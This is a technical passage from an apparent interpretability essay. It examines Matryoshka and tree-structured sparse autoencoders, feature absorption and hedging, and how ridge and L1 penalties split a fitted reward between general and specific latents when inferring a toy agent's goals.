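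Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. If an agent's idea of a gem is similarly distributed, many neurons will be active together on most gems, and it will be hard to divide the reward between them by fitting, as it was with "yellow" and "line". Neurons may be more useful for the interventions described above. Shone and Dunlap's companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that neurons steer a language model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. An investigator could therefore test a candidate goal without first training an SAE, though a narrow gem neuron might also carry a "gem" component.

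In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda also objects that neurons may matter in combinations that their separate descriptions don't reveal. A linear reward can't represent such a combination. Suppose an agent wants blue squares but has no interest in blue circles or red squares, and its network has separate neurons for "blue" and "square". If it meets all three equally often, least squares gives each neuron a weight of one third. The fitted reward is then 0.67 for a blue square and 0.33 for each of the other two. A "blue square" latent from a large SAE, which earlier looked like an unwanted merger of two concepts, would describe this agent's goal exactly. To express the same goal with neurons, the investigator would have to add a term for the two firing together, and would again need evidence about which combinations to include.

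## How nested dictionaries are trained and what they improve

An investigator who wants to read an agent's goal at several granularities could train several SAEs, as Leask and colleagues recommend. Training a Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, takes less compute because a single run produces dictionaries of several sizes, one inside another. Bussmann, Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda introduced Matryoshka SAEs in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* to stop large dictionaries from losing their general latents. If they work as intended, a dictionary with latents for red, blue and green gems would also keep one for gems in general.

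### One encoder and several reconstructions

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE. The difference is that researchers choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the size of the whole dictionary, and train the first $m$ latents to reconstruct the activation alone for each size $m$ in the series:

$$\hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \{m_1,\dots,m_n\}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 .$$

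A prefix is the first $m$ latents. A latent in the smallest prefix contributes to every reconstruction, while one outside the second-largest prefix contributes only to the reconstruction from the largest prefix. Training therefore tends to put widely useful latents first and specialised ones later. In the language-model version, a BatchTopK limit on the whole dictionary enforces sparsity, and a small extra term (omitted here) revives latents that have stopped firing.

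The encoder computes each activity $z_i$ only once, so a latent can't be on for a small prefix and off for a larger one. This protects a parent latent from absorption. In the earlier two-feature example, the parent feature "starts with S" occurred alone on 20% of inputs and together with the child feature "is the word short" on another 10%. Suppose the smallest prefix contains only the parent latent, and the full dictionary also contains a latent for the child.

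The full dictionary can reconstruct "short" exactly whether or not the parent latent fires, so an ordinary SAE turns the parent latent off to reduce activity. The small prefix cannot represent "short" at all without the parent latent, and its squared error on that word is then 2. If the parent latent fires, only the child's component is missing, and the error is 1. Over all inputs, the small prefix has an average error of 0.2 with the absorbing code and 0.1 with the faithful one.

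This protection has limits. If each reconstruction also carries a penalty $\lambda$ on total activity, the faithful code has the lower loss only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.63. The parent must also first appear in a smaller prefix than the child. If both first appear in the same prefix, every reconstruction includes either both latents or neither, so the loss does not discourage absorption between them. A first prefix of 2,048 latents can contain many such pairs.

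### From a toy tree to Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial activations with a known tree of features, in which each child feature occurred only with its parent. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents, one for every feature. When a child feature was present, its parent's latent stopped activating in the ordinary SAE but stayed active in the Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also closely matched the true features.

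They then looked at a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents, and the general latent no longer fired on them. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had latents for both names, but its general latent still fired on them. This is a single example, but it shows the Matryoshka SAE working as intended at a much larger size than the SAE whose general latent had stopped firing on the names.

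The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary had 65,536 latents, with smaller prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The researchers trained versions with five sparsity levels and compared them with six other SAE designs. At an L0 of 40, the comparison with BatchTopK was:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
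| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Noise is unlikely to explain a fall as large as 0.49 to 0.05, and the theory also predicts it. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions were slightly worse, and with five prefixes it took about 50% longer to train. The worse reconstruction may matter little in practice. When Bussmann and colleagues fed reconstructions back into Gemma, its predictions of text worsened about as much with a Matryoshka SAE as with the other designs, at least at higher L0.

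Matryoshka SAEs also did best on two concept-removal tests, but this is weaker evidence because Chanin questioned both tests in an audit of SAEBench. A language model judged Matryoshka latents about as easy to describe as BatchTopK latents, so nesting doesn't seem to make individual latents much clearer, even though it makes the general ones more complete.

Bussmann and colleagues' comparison of dictionary sizes is more directly relevant to splitting. They trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On almost all measures, larger Matryoshka SAEs did as well as or better than smaller ones, while other designs often got worse with size. An investigator could therefore add latents for rare situations with less risk of damaging the general ones.

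The least encouraging result for someone studying a game-playing agent comes from a model trained only on chess. Researchers know which features matter in chess, such as which piece occupies a square. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the board and its features about as well as other designs at low L0, and slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that high L0 was unsuitable because the model's activations have only 512 coordinates. The activations of the shape-sorting agent described earlier have only 256. These tests didn't measure absorption, though, so Matryoshka SAEs could still have had more complete general latents.

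### What the separate prefixes contain

Any prefix of a Matryoshka SAE can serve as a smaller dictionary on its own. Bussmann and colleagues tested this on another Matryoshka SAE, with 36,864 latents, by training an ordinary BatchTopK SAE to match each prefix in size and L0.

| Latents in prefix | Active on average |
|---|---|
| 2,304 | 22 |
| 4,608 | 25 |
| 9,216 | 27 |
| 18,432 | 29 |
| 36,864 | 32 |

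The first 2,304 latents are about 6% of the dictionary but account for more than two thirds of the activity on an average token. The last 18,432 add only three active latents. Most of the narrow latents therefore fire rarely, as in ordinary large dictionaries.

At every size, the separately trained SAE explained more variance than the prefix. The gap in how well the language model predicted text shrank as the prefixes grew. A prefix is therefore a usable small dictionary, but not the best one of its size. Bussmann and colleagues didn't report absorption for each prefix, so the rate of 0.05 describes only a complete dictionary.

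The researchers also have to choose the prefixes. In shorter training runs with 65,536 latents, using three prefixes instead of five improved reconstruction but worsened absorption. Using ten lowered absorption slightly but worsened reconstruction and made the latents less interpretable. Choosing the sizes at random during training gave similar or slightly worse results than fixed sizes. The exact number of prefixes doesn't seem critical, but the positions of their boundaries affect which parent latents are protected from absorption by which children. Nesting therefore requires choosing several dictionary sizes instead of one, and an investigator could still miss a useful level between two of them.

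### Hedging in the small prefixes

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, argue that Matryoshka SAEs replace absorption with hedging, the merging of correlated features in a dictionary with too few latents. A latent that should represent one feature also picks up part of another that has no latent of its own. The two errors have nearly opposite causes:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
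|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Gets worse with | More latents | Fewer latents |
| Relation between features | Parent and child | Any correlation |
| Effect on the parent latent | Encoder changes, so the latent misses cases | Encoder and decoder both mix in another feature |

The example of words starting with S shows why a small prefix hedges. Suppose the parent latent's direction tilts by an angle $\theta$ from "starts with S" towards "is the word short", and the child latent corrects the full reconstruction whenever the word is "short". If the small prefix's error counts $\beta$ times as much as the full dictionary's, the total error is

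$$\underbrace{\beta\left[0.2\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)\right]}_{\text{small prefix}} + \underbrace{0.2\sin^2\theta}_{\text{full dictionary}}, \qquad \text{lowest when } \tan 2\theta = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta} .$$

A standard Matryoshka SAE has $\beta = 1$, so the best tilt is about 13 degrees. This ignores the sparsity penalty and any decoder bias, but it gives a rough comparison of the three codes:

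| Code | Error of small prefix | Error of full dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Faithful | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Tilted by 13 degrees | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

So the loss that makes the absorbing code worse than the faithful one also makes a hedged code better than both. A separate SAE with only one latent would tilt further, by 22.5 degrees, because its latent isn't also used in a larger reconstruction. This could be one reason the ordinary SAEs explained more variance than prefixes of the same size.

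Hedging would affect a gem latent too. If 70% of gems are red, 25% blue and 5% green, the single latent that best reconstructs them leans towards red. With the directions from the earlier example, its activity would be 1.39 on a red gem, 0.92 on a blue one and 0.80 on a green one. "Gem" is still a fair description of the latent, because it's active on every gem, though not equally.

Chanin and colleagues observed hedging in SAEs with a single latent trained on two artificial features. When the child feature occurred on a fifth of the parent's inputs, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, and the same calculation for a one-latent SAE gives 0.24. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't help, because adding the child doesn't make the latent fire on any more inputs. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of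 the second. Adding a second latent removed the hedging in tests where the features were correlated but neither was a special case of the other.

To measure hedging in language models, they took a trained SAE with $L$ latents, added 64 more and continued training it. They also continued training a copy without the additions. If an old latent had been standing in for a missing feature, that feature should move out of it once it has its own latent. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between old latent $i$'s decoder direction in the extended SAE and in the copy. The hedging degree is the part of this difference that lies in the space of the new latents' directions, less what random directions would give:

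$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{random}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big),$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto a set of directions. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used for such links and for other kinds.

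On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer had a much higher hedging degree than larger ones. The hedging degree kept falling as the dictionary grew but hadn't reached zero at 65,536 latents. The first prefix in the main Matryoshka experiment had 2,048 latents, well within the range where ordinary SAEs hedge heavily. But Chanin and colleagues didn't measure the hedging degree of Matryoshka prefixes. Their claim about hedging in these prefixes rests on the prefixes' similarity to small SAEs, a toy model and benchmark results. I expect real prefixes to hedge, though probably less than separate SAEs of the same size.

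They propose lowering the weight $\beta$ on the smaller prefixes. In the S-word example, a $\beta$ of 0.25 reduces the best tilt to under 6 degrees, but it also weakens the protection against absorption. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 made the two errors nearly cancel. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise left slight hedging towards the most common child and slight absorption by the rarest. If gem colours behaved the same way, the gem latent would lean towards red and respond too weakly to green.

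On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues trained ten Matryoshka SAEs for each of several weightings. Giving each prefix 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing and reduced splitting compared with both standard Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs, while absorption stayed low. Bussmann and colleagues had found that a different weighting in favour of the full dictionary worsened absorption. Both results could hold if slightly reducing the weight on smaller prefixes helps, but reducing it further removes too much of the protection against absorption. Changing the weights trades one of the two errors for the other, and neither study found a setting that avoided both.

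Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) conclude in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE with the wrong L0 fails to separate the network's features. The investigator still has to choose L0 when training a Matryoshka SAE.

### When the narrow latents drop out

If sparsity is strong, nesting could preserve a general latent at the expense of the specific ones. *HiPACE*, whose comparison of shared and separate latents appeared earlier, includes a version of the calculation for Matryoshka SAEs. Suppose the smallest prefix already has a latent along the parent direction. Each child that is present then adds a component of length $\alpha$, and the SAE can represent it by activating one more latent. This costs $\lambda$ and removes an error of $\alpha^2$, so it lowers the loss only if

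$$\lambda < \alpha^2 .$$

With two children present and $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit is 0.25. Without a parent latent, separate child latents remained the better choice up to a penalty of 0.5. For penalties between 0.25 and 0.5, the nested dictionary would represent only "gem", while a dictionary of specialised latents would still distinguish the colours. An investigator using the nested dictionary might find no latents for colour and conclude that colour doesn't matter to the agent.

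The result depends on the first latent pointing exactly along the parent direction. *HiPACE* acknowledges that this requires an extra assumption, because the average activation contains the children's components as well as the parent's. In effect, the calculation assumes that there is no feature hedging in the smallest prefix. It also applies an explicit penalty for each active latent, while most recent SAEs limit the number of active latents directly.

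In simulations that met its assumptions, the threshold fell as predicted. The tests on a real language model, Pythia-160M, mainly concern ordinary TopK SAEs. The researchers preregistered a prediction that their threshold would correlate negatively, at −0.6 or below, with how often one latent dominated a family of related words, but the correlation was +0.41. They attributed this to differences in family size and developed another measure, based on how closely decoder directions matched parent and child concepts. On new word families, this measure gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. These results support a link between the theory and ordinary dictionaries, but they don't test the lower threshold for Matryoshka SAEs.

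*HiPACE* also dismisses hedging as an explanation for its results because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents were closely aligned (median cosine similarity 0.94). But hedging, as Chanin and colleagues define it, adds the same unwanted component to both directions, so we would expect close alignment with or without it.

### Whether the same latents come back

An investigator would have little reason to base a reading of an agent's goal on a hierarchy that changed when the SAE was retrained from a different random start. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured how similar the latents are across training runs. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the total similarity of their decoder directions, then averaged the cosine similarities, ignoring sign.

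For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity between paired latents was about 0.80. This is better than some earlier results suggested; one study of standard SAEs had found an overlap of only about 30%. More similar pairs also tended to be closer in meaning. When a language model rated how well the descriptions of paired latents agreed, pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

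Common latents returned much more reliably than rare ones:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

Song and colleagues compared seven SAE designs, including a Matryoshka SAE, and TopK and BatchTopK scored highest for reproducibility. Nesting therefore doesn't seem to make a dictionary more reproducible overall. But the general latents in the small prefixes fire more often than the specific ones that come later, so they should reappear more reliably across training runs if the pattern in the table holds within a Matryoshka SAE. A gem latent would then be a safer basis for a claim about the agent than a green-gem latent.

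Two SAE runs can get a low agreement score even when both have found the right features. In one simulation with 80 true features and 160 latents, the latents matched true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each run could pick a different set of good matches. High agreement can also be misleading, because absorption and hedging both follow from the loss function, so separate runs may make the same mistake. Retraining can reveal latents that depend on chance, but it can't show that a gem latent responds equally to every colour.

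### Two other ways to impose a hierarchy

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents from broad to narrow without recording which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build these links into the dictionary. They arrange the latents in layers and assign each one a parent in an earlier layer, or a root that is always available. A latent can fire only if its parent does:

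$$z_c^{*} = \begin{cases} z_c & \text{if its parent fires or is the root,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For example, if the red-gem latent's parent is the gem latent, the red-gem latent can be active only when the gem latent is. Training also requires each layer, together with all the earlier ones, to reconstruct the activation, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. Occasionally, the training procedure reassigns latents that never fire to parents whose inputs still have large errors. Absorption is still possible because a narrow latent attached to the root can fire without the relevant general latent.

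Cao and colleagues' second requirement for calling two latents parent and child is that both decoder directions point towards the child's concept, which they estimate with a linear probe. They added it because two latents can fire together without being parent and child. For example, one latent fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active whenever another latent fired on political words such as "Republican".

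On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs avoided absorption and splitting about as well as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. They also had substantially more parent-child pairs in which both directions were among the five closest to the probe. This test somewhat favours Tree SAEs, since Cao and colleagues designed the training to meet it. Hedging could also improve the result, because a parent latent that has picked up part of its child will point more towards the child's concept.

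Matching pursuit takes a different approach and changes how the encoder chooses latents. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, start with the activation as the residual $r$, the part still to be explained. At each step, the encoder finds the decoder direction that best matches the residual and subtracts its contribution:

$$j = \arg\max_i\; d_i \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_j \cdot r)\,d_j .$$

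The new residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen. This favours perpendicular directions for parents and their children but allows siblings to have similar ones. In a network, the directions for "red gem" and "pink gem" might well be similar, and an SAE that forced them apart would distort them.

Costa and colleagues tested this on an artificial tree with 20 features. Ordinary SAEs absorbed parent features into their children. A Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption but made siblings point partly away from each other. A matching pursuit SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations unless the siblings were very similar. It also reconstructed the activations of four image models better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents.

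These advantages didn't carry over to hierarchies in GPT-2 Small, where Cao and colleagues found that matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of the four designs but more absorption and splitting than even an ordinary TopK SAE. The gem example suggests why. Suppose a dictionary has both a gem direction $p$ and a specialised red-gem direction $(p + c_{\text{red}})/\sqrt2$. A red gem's activation has an inner product of 1 with the first and 1.41 with the second. Matching pursuit therefore chooses the specialised latent, which explains the whole activation, so the gem latent doesn't fire. Choosing latents one at a time prevents this only if the dictionary already has separate directions for "gem" and "red".

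| Design | Structure imposed | Explicit parent links | Absorption in GPT-2 Small, compared with TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Early latents reconstruct the activation alone | No | Lower |
| Tree SAE | Children fire only with their parents, and early layers reconstruct alone | Yes | Lower |
| Matching pursuit | Each latent explains what earlier choices left over | No | Higher |

A Tree SAE could save an investigator some work by listing each latent's children directly. In a Matryoshka SAE, the investigator would have to find a gem latent's children by looking for latents that fire along with it, which could turn up unrelated ones, as with the political latent. But Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Tree SAE's pairs are also unrelated and that it has more latents that never fire than other designs do, so the investigator would still need to check that the latents listed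 under "gem" respond to gems.

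## Fitting a reward over a nested dictionary

Suppose an investigator trains a Matryoshka SAE on the gem-collecting agent and nesting works perfectly. The dictionary has a gem latent with an activity of 1 on every gem, and red, blue and green latents with an activity of 1 on gems of their own colour. The fitted reward for a red gem is the sum of the "gem" and "red" weights. Lowering the gem weight and raising all three colour weights by the same amount leaves the reward of every gem in the data unchanged, so the penalty on large weights determines how the reward is split between the gem and colour weights.

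### How the penalty divides the reward

With plentiful data, the fit pins down the total reward $v_c$ for a gem of each colour $c$. The penalty then only has to choose the gem weight $w$, because each colour weight must be $v_c - w$. With $K$ colours, ridge and L1 choose the $w$ that minimises, respectively,

$$w^2 + \sum_{c=1}^{K} (v_c - w)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad |w| + \sum_{c=1}^{K} |v_c - w| .$$

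The first term in each expression is the distance from $w$ to zero, squared for ridge. Both expressions therefore measure how far $w$ is from the numbers $0, v_1, \dots, v_K$. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. So ridge sets the gem weight to the mean of zero and the colours' values, and L1 sets it to their median.

If every gem is worth 1, the list is 0, 1, 1, 1. Ridge gives the gem latent a weight of 3/4 and each colour latent 1/4. L1 gives the gem latent a weight of 1 and each colour latent 0.

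The two fits predict the same reward for every gem in the data but differ on a yellow gem, which activates only the gem latent. L1 predicts a reward of 1 for it and ridge predicts 0.75. The ridge prediction also depends on how finely the dictionary divides colour, because the gem latent's share of the reward is $K/(K+1)$ for $K$ colours. With 20 hues instead of three colours, ridge would predict 0.95 for the same agent.

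### Exceptions and lists

Suppose green gems are worthless to the agent. The list is 0, 1, 1, 0, and any number from 0 to 1 is a median. If the gem weight is 1, the green weight is −1, and an investigator would report that the agent wants gems except green ones. If the gem weight is 0, red and blue each have a weight of 1, and the investigator would report that the agent wants red gems and blue gems. Both descriptions have a total penalty of 2, and so does every mixture of them. The yellow gem is worth 1 under the first description and 0 under the second.

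| Agent wants | Ridge: gem / red / blue / green | L1: gem / red / blue / green |
|---|---|---|
| All gems | 0.75 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 1 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Red and blue gems | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 / −0.5 | Tie between 1 / 0 / 0 / −1 and 0 / 1 / 1 / 0 |
| Only red gems | 0.25 / 0.75 / −0.25 / −0.25 | 0 / 1 / 0 / 0 |

Ridge regression has a unique solution, but its weights are easy to misread. The agent in the second row is indifferent to green gems, but the weight of −0.5 makes it look as if the agent dislikes them.

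Adding a fourth colour, which the agent also wants, breaks the L1 tie. The list of wanted colours now has an L1 norm of 3, while "gems except green" still has a norm of 2. In general, if the agent wants all but $m$ of $K$ colours, the exception has norm $1 + m$ and the list has norm $K - m$, so the exception's norm is smaller when $K > 2m + 1$.

So splitting can still change the description of a goal even when the dictionary keeps a parent latent. Suppose a larger dictionary has latents for four shades of red but none for red gems in general. For the agent that wants only red gems, listing the four shades has an L1 penalty of 4, while "gems except blue and green" has a penalty of 3. The L1 fit therefore describes the agent as wanting gems in general, with two exceptions. An intermediate latent for red gems would prevent this, because it expresses the goal with a penalty of 1.

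The scale of the latents can also break the tie. If the gem latent had an activity of 2 on every gem, a weight of 0.5 would have the same effect as a weight of 1, and the penalty for the exception would be 1.5 instead of 2. How strongly a network represents "gem" compared with "red" may have nothing to do with what the agent wants. Dividing each latent by its standard deviation, as Movva and colleagues do, removes the effect of scale but makes the penalty depend on how often each latent is active. If 10% of states contain a gem, in the usual 70:25:5 ratio of colours, the penalty is 0.37 for the exception and 0.41 for the list.

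### What happens to a rare colour

With limited data, the penalty affects the predicted rewards as well as how they are divided among the latents. The earlier example had 70 red gems, 25 blue and 5 green, with a penalty of 5. Fitting over the colour latents alone gave a green gem a reward of 0.50 with ridge and zero with L1, even though the agent valued all gems equally. Adding the gem latent raises these rewards to 0.85 with ridge and 0.95 with L1.

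Ridge improves because the implied prior changes. The rewards for two colours now share the gem weight, so their prior correlation is 0.5 instead of zero. The 95 red and blue gems therefore count as evidence about green ones. The benefit is larger when the dictionary splits further. With 20 latents covering five gems each, L1 gave every latent a weight of zero. When a gem latent is added, L1 gives it a weight of 0.95.

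The gem latent makes the fit worse for an agent that really does treat green gems differently:

| Agent wants | True value of a green gem | Colours only: ridge / L1 | Gem and colours: ridge / L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gems | 1 | 0.50 / 0 | 0.85 / 0.95 |
| Red and blue gems | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.27 / 0.83 |
| Only red gems | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.14 / 0 |

For the agent that wants red and blue gems, the L1 fit gives "gem" a weight of 0.83 and green a weight of zero, because with only five green gems, a negative weight on green would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. With the other counts fixed, it would take seven green gems for green to get a nonzero weight, and 20 to lower its predicted reward to 0.25. A dictionary of colours alone gets this agent right only because it treats any rare colour as worthless, whereas a nested dictionary treats a rare colour like the rest of its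 family. The nested dictionary's default is probably better when the family is a real category for the agent, but it is still a default, so the investigator should report how many green gems the agent met.

More data doesn't remove the tie. With ten times as many gems of each colour, L1 predicts rewards of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.10 for red, blue and green, and it can reach those predictions with any gem weight from 0.10 to 0.98. The software will return one of these solutions, and which one may depend on its starting point.

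Nesting makes it easier to compare granularities, because the gem latent in a small prefix is the same latent in the full dictionary. An investigator can fit the reward over the prefix, then refit it with the colour latents added and check how the gem weight changes. With an L1 penalty, the gem weight stays at 0.95 for the agent that wants all gems and falls from 0.65 to zero for the agent that wants only red ones. With a ridge penalty, it falls from 0.95 to 0.69 even for the agent that wants all gems, so comparing predicted rewards is safer than comparing weights.

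### When the gem latent is imperfect

These results assume that the gem latent responds equally to every gem, which hedging would prevent. The lone gem latent described earlier had an activity of 1.39 on red gems, 0.92 on blue and 0.80 on green. If a nested dictionary had a gem latent like that, and the colour latents still had an activity of 1, the L1 fit would give weights of 0.72 to "gem", 0 to red, 0.34 to blue and 0.42 to green. An agent that wants all gems equally would then seem to have an extra liking for blue and green ones.

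Absorption can mislead in a similar way. If the gem latent doesn't fire on green gems, the correct reward gives a weight of 1 to both "gem" and "green gem". Someone reading the descriptions would add the two and conclude that green gems are worth twice as much as other gems. The weights alone are therefore a poor summary when parent and child latents are in the same fit. It is better to calculate the predicted reward for each kind of object from the latents that actually fire on it.

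### Letting the data choose where to merge

Ordinary ridge and L1 penalties treat the gem latent as one more feature. Yan and Bien give the parents a definite role. Their method, which outperformed the lasso on rare words in hotel reviews, starts from a tree whose leaves are the narrow features. Every node $u$ has a weight $w_u$, and the total weight of leaf $j$ is the sum of the weights on the path from the root down to it:

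$$v_j = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{path}(j)} w_u .$$

If every node below "gem" has a weight of zero, all gem colours share one value, which amounts to merging them. The fit minimises the usual squared error plus the penalty

$$\lambda\Big(\alpha \sum_{u \neq \text{root}} |w_u| \;+\; (1-\alpha) \sum_j |v_j|\Big).$$

The first sum encourages merging, and the second encourages leaves to have no effect. Yan and Bien choose $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ by cross-validation, so which branches merge, and how far up the tree, depends on the data. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives the ordinary lasso on the narrow features.

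The first sum does not penalise the root's weight, so if "gem" were the root, its weight would be the median of the colours' values without the extra zero. For the agent that wants red and blue gems, the median of 1, 1 and 0 is 1, and the fit would be "gems except green". But a maze also contains doors and walls, so "gem" would normally be one branch of a larger tree. Its weight would then be penalised, and the tie would return.

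The value of $\alpha$ also determines what the fit predicts for a colour missing from the agent's recorded trajectories. Suppose the SAE's training data included yellow gems, so the tree has a yellow leaf, but the trajectories contain none. If the gem node contributes $w$, leaving yellow at the family's value adds $(1-\alpha)w$ to the penalty, and cancelling that value to make yellow worthless adds $\alpha w$. The fit predicts that yellow gems are worth as much as the family if $\alpha$ is above one half, and nothing if it is below. Cross-validation picks $\alpha$ using other features, so the prediction for yellow depends on whether merging helped with those. This is a sensible way to generalise, but the prediction is not based on any evidence about yellow gems.

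Yan and Bien bound the method's prediction error. With a suitable $\alpha$, the bound is proportional to either the number of leaves with a nonzero value or the number of branches needed to group leaves with equal values, whichever is smaller. If an agent wants 20 hues equally, its reward has 20 nonzero leaves but needs only one branch. The method should therefore predict well if either the narrow or the merged description is short, though the bound doesn't guarantee that individual weights are right.

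The hotel data include a test of whether the merging level should vary across the tree. Cutting the whole tree at one height, which resembles picking a single dictionary size, gave a mean squared error of 0.882 with 1,700 reviews, between the tree penalty's 0.870 and the lasso's 0.894. With all the training reviews, the single cut did about as well as the other two, with an error of 0.731, so choosing the level separately for each branch helped a little when data were scarce. A rule that merged words until each group was common enough did much worse than the other three methods, with errors of 0.971 on 1,700 reviews and 0.956 on the full training set.

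With 1,700 reviews, the tree penalty merged 2,244 of the 2,397 adjectives into 224 groups and left the other 153 separate. More than 70% of those 153 appeared in at least 1% of reviews, so most of the words that kept separate weights had enough data to support them. An investigator would likewise want the gem colours that keep separate weights to be mostly those with enough data.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025) compares its method with a family of stricter tree penalties, under which a child can be active only when its ancestors are. Applied to reward weights, this rule would exclude a description that puts weight on red gems and blue gems but none on their parent, gems. It would also require some weight on gems, however small, even for an agent that wants only red gems.

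All of these methods need a tree supplied from outside the fit, such as one built from an SAE's decoder directions or from the explicit links in a Tree SAE.

### A nested dictionary of preferences

Movva and colleagues used nested dictionaries to study human preference data. Their loss adds two reconstruction errors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_8 + \mathcal{L}_{32},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_q$ is the error when only the first $q$ latents rebuild the difference between two responses. They say that this encourages a mixture of coarse and fine latents and so makes the results depend less on the chosen dictionary size and L0.

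That is plausible, but they don't report comparing the SAE with one trained without the nested loss, or comparing the fitted preferences at different sizes. They still advise tuning, with more latents for datasets with more varied prompts and a higher L0 for very long responses.

Their main estimates also don't show how parents and children share a reward, because they come from a separate regression for each latent. In the gem example, suppose the agent always chooses a gem over an empty cell. Separate regressions would give positive effects to "gem", "red", "blue" and "green". They couldn't show whether a gem's colour also matters, which is what the child weights in a joint fit are supposed to measure.

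### Brain responses and the first 128 latents

One study does fit broad and narrow latents together, though it fits them to brain scans. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used high-resolution brain scans of eight people who each listened to 200 sentences three times. For each voxel, a small patch of the scanned brain, they averaged the three responses to each sentence and tried to predict these averages from the language model Gemma 2 2B's representations of the same sentences.

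Their features came from a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents and prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192. They averaged each latent's activity over the words of a sentence and added the sentence's average surprisal, which measures how improbable its words were under the model, as one more feature. For each voxel, they kept the 8,000 latents most correlated with the response, used the lasso to select a few of them, and fitted the final weights with ridge regression. They scored predictions on sentences left out of the fit.

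The Matryoshka latents predicted voxel responses about as well as Gemma's full activations, and somewhat better than an ordinary SAE with about 16,000 latents. Across the brain's language regions, the fits used 828 different latents but drew disproportionately on the first 128, which make up 0.4% of the dictionary. A regression restricted to those 128 predicted responses better than one that could use any of the more than 30,000 others. Lepori and colleagues found a similar reliance on early latents in a separate dataset of people listening to stories. They conclude that the language regions respond mainly to general features.

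The main difficulty is that early latents are also more frequent, and it is easier to fit a weight for a frequent latent. A latent that is on for five of 200 sentences gives a weight with a standard error more than three times as large as one that is on for half of them. Lepori and colleagues counted how many sentences activate the latents in each part of the dictionary:

| Position in the dictionary | Latents | Active on at least one sentence | Active on at least 50 |
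|---|---|---|---|
| First 128 | 128 | 122 | 45 |
| Up to 512 | 384 | 342 | 48 |
| Up to 2,048 | 1,536 | 1,186 | 41 |
| Up to 8,192 | 6,144 | 3,397 | 51 |
| Up to 32,768 | 24,576 | 5,921 | 37 |

They point out that the later parts contain thousands of active latents, so the result isn't due to empty features. The last column is better evidence for their conclusion. Outside the first 128 latents, 177 fire on at least 50 sentences, about four times as many as inside, so both regressions had frequent features available.

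However, the regression on later latents had to select those 177 from the 10,846 that fire at all, using about 160 training sentences at a time. If that many latents were independent and unrelated to a voxel, the highest correlation among them would still be about 0.3 by chance, compared with about 0.2 among 122. The larger search therefore picks up more noise. Comparing early and late latents matched for both frequency and number would show whether generality itself matters.

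The lasso also biases the count of selected latents because its L1 penalty favours one broad latent over several narrow ones that together fit the reward equally well, as in the gem example. This could partly explain why the regression selected mostly early latents when all were available, but it can't explain the result for the restricted regressions.

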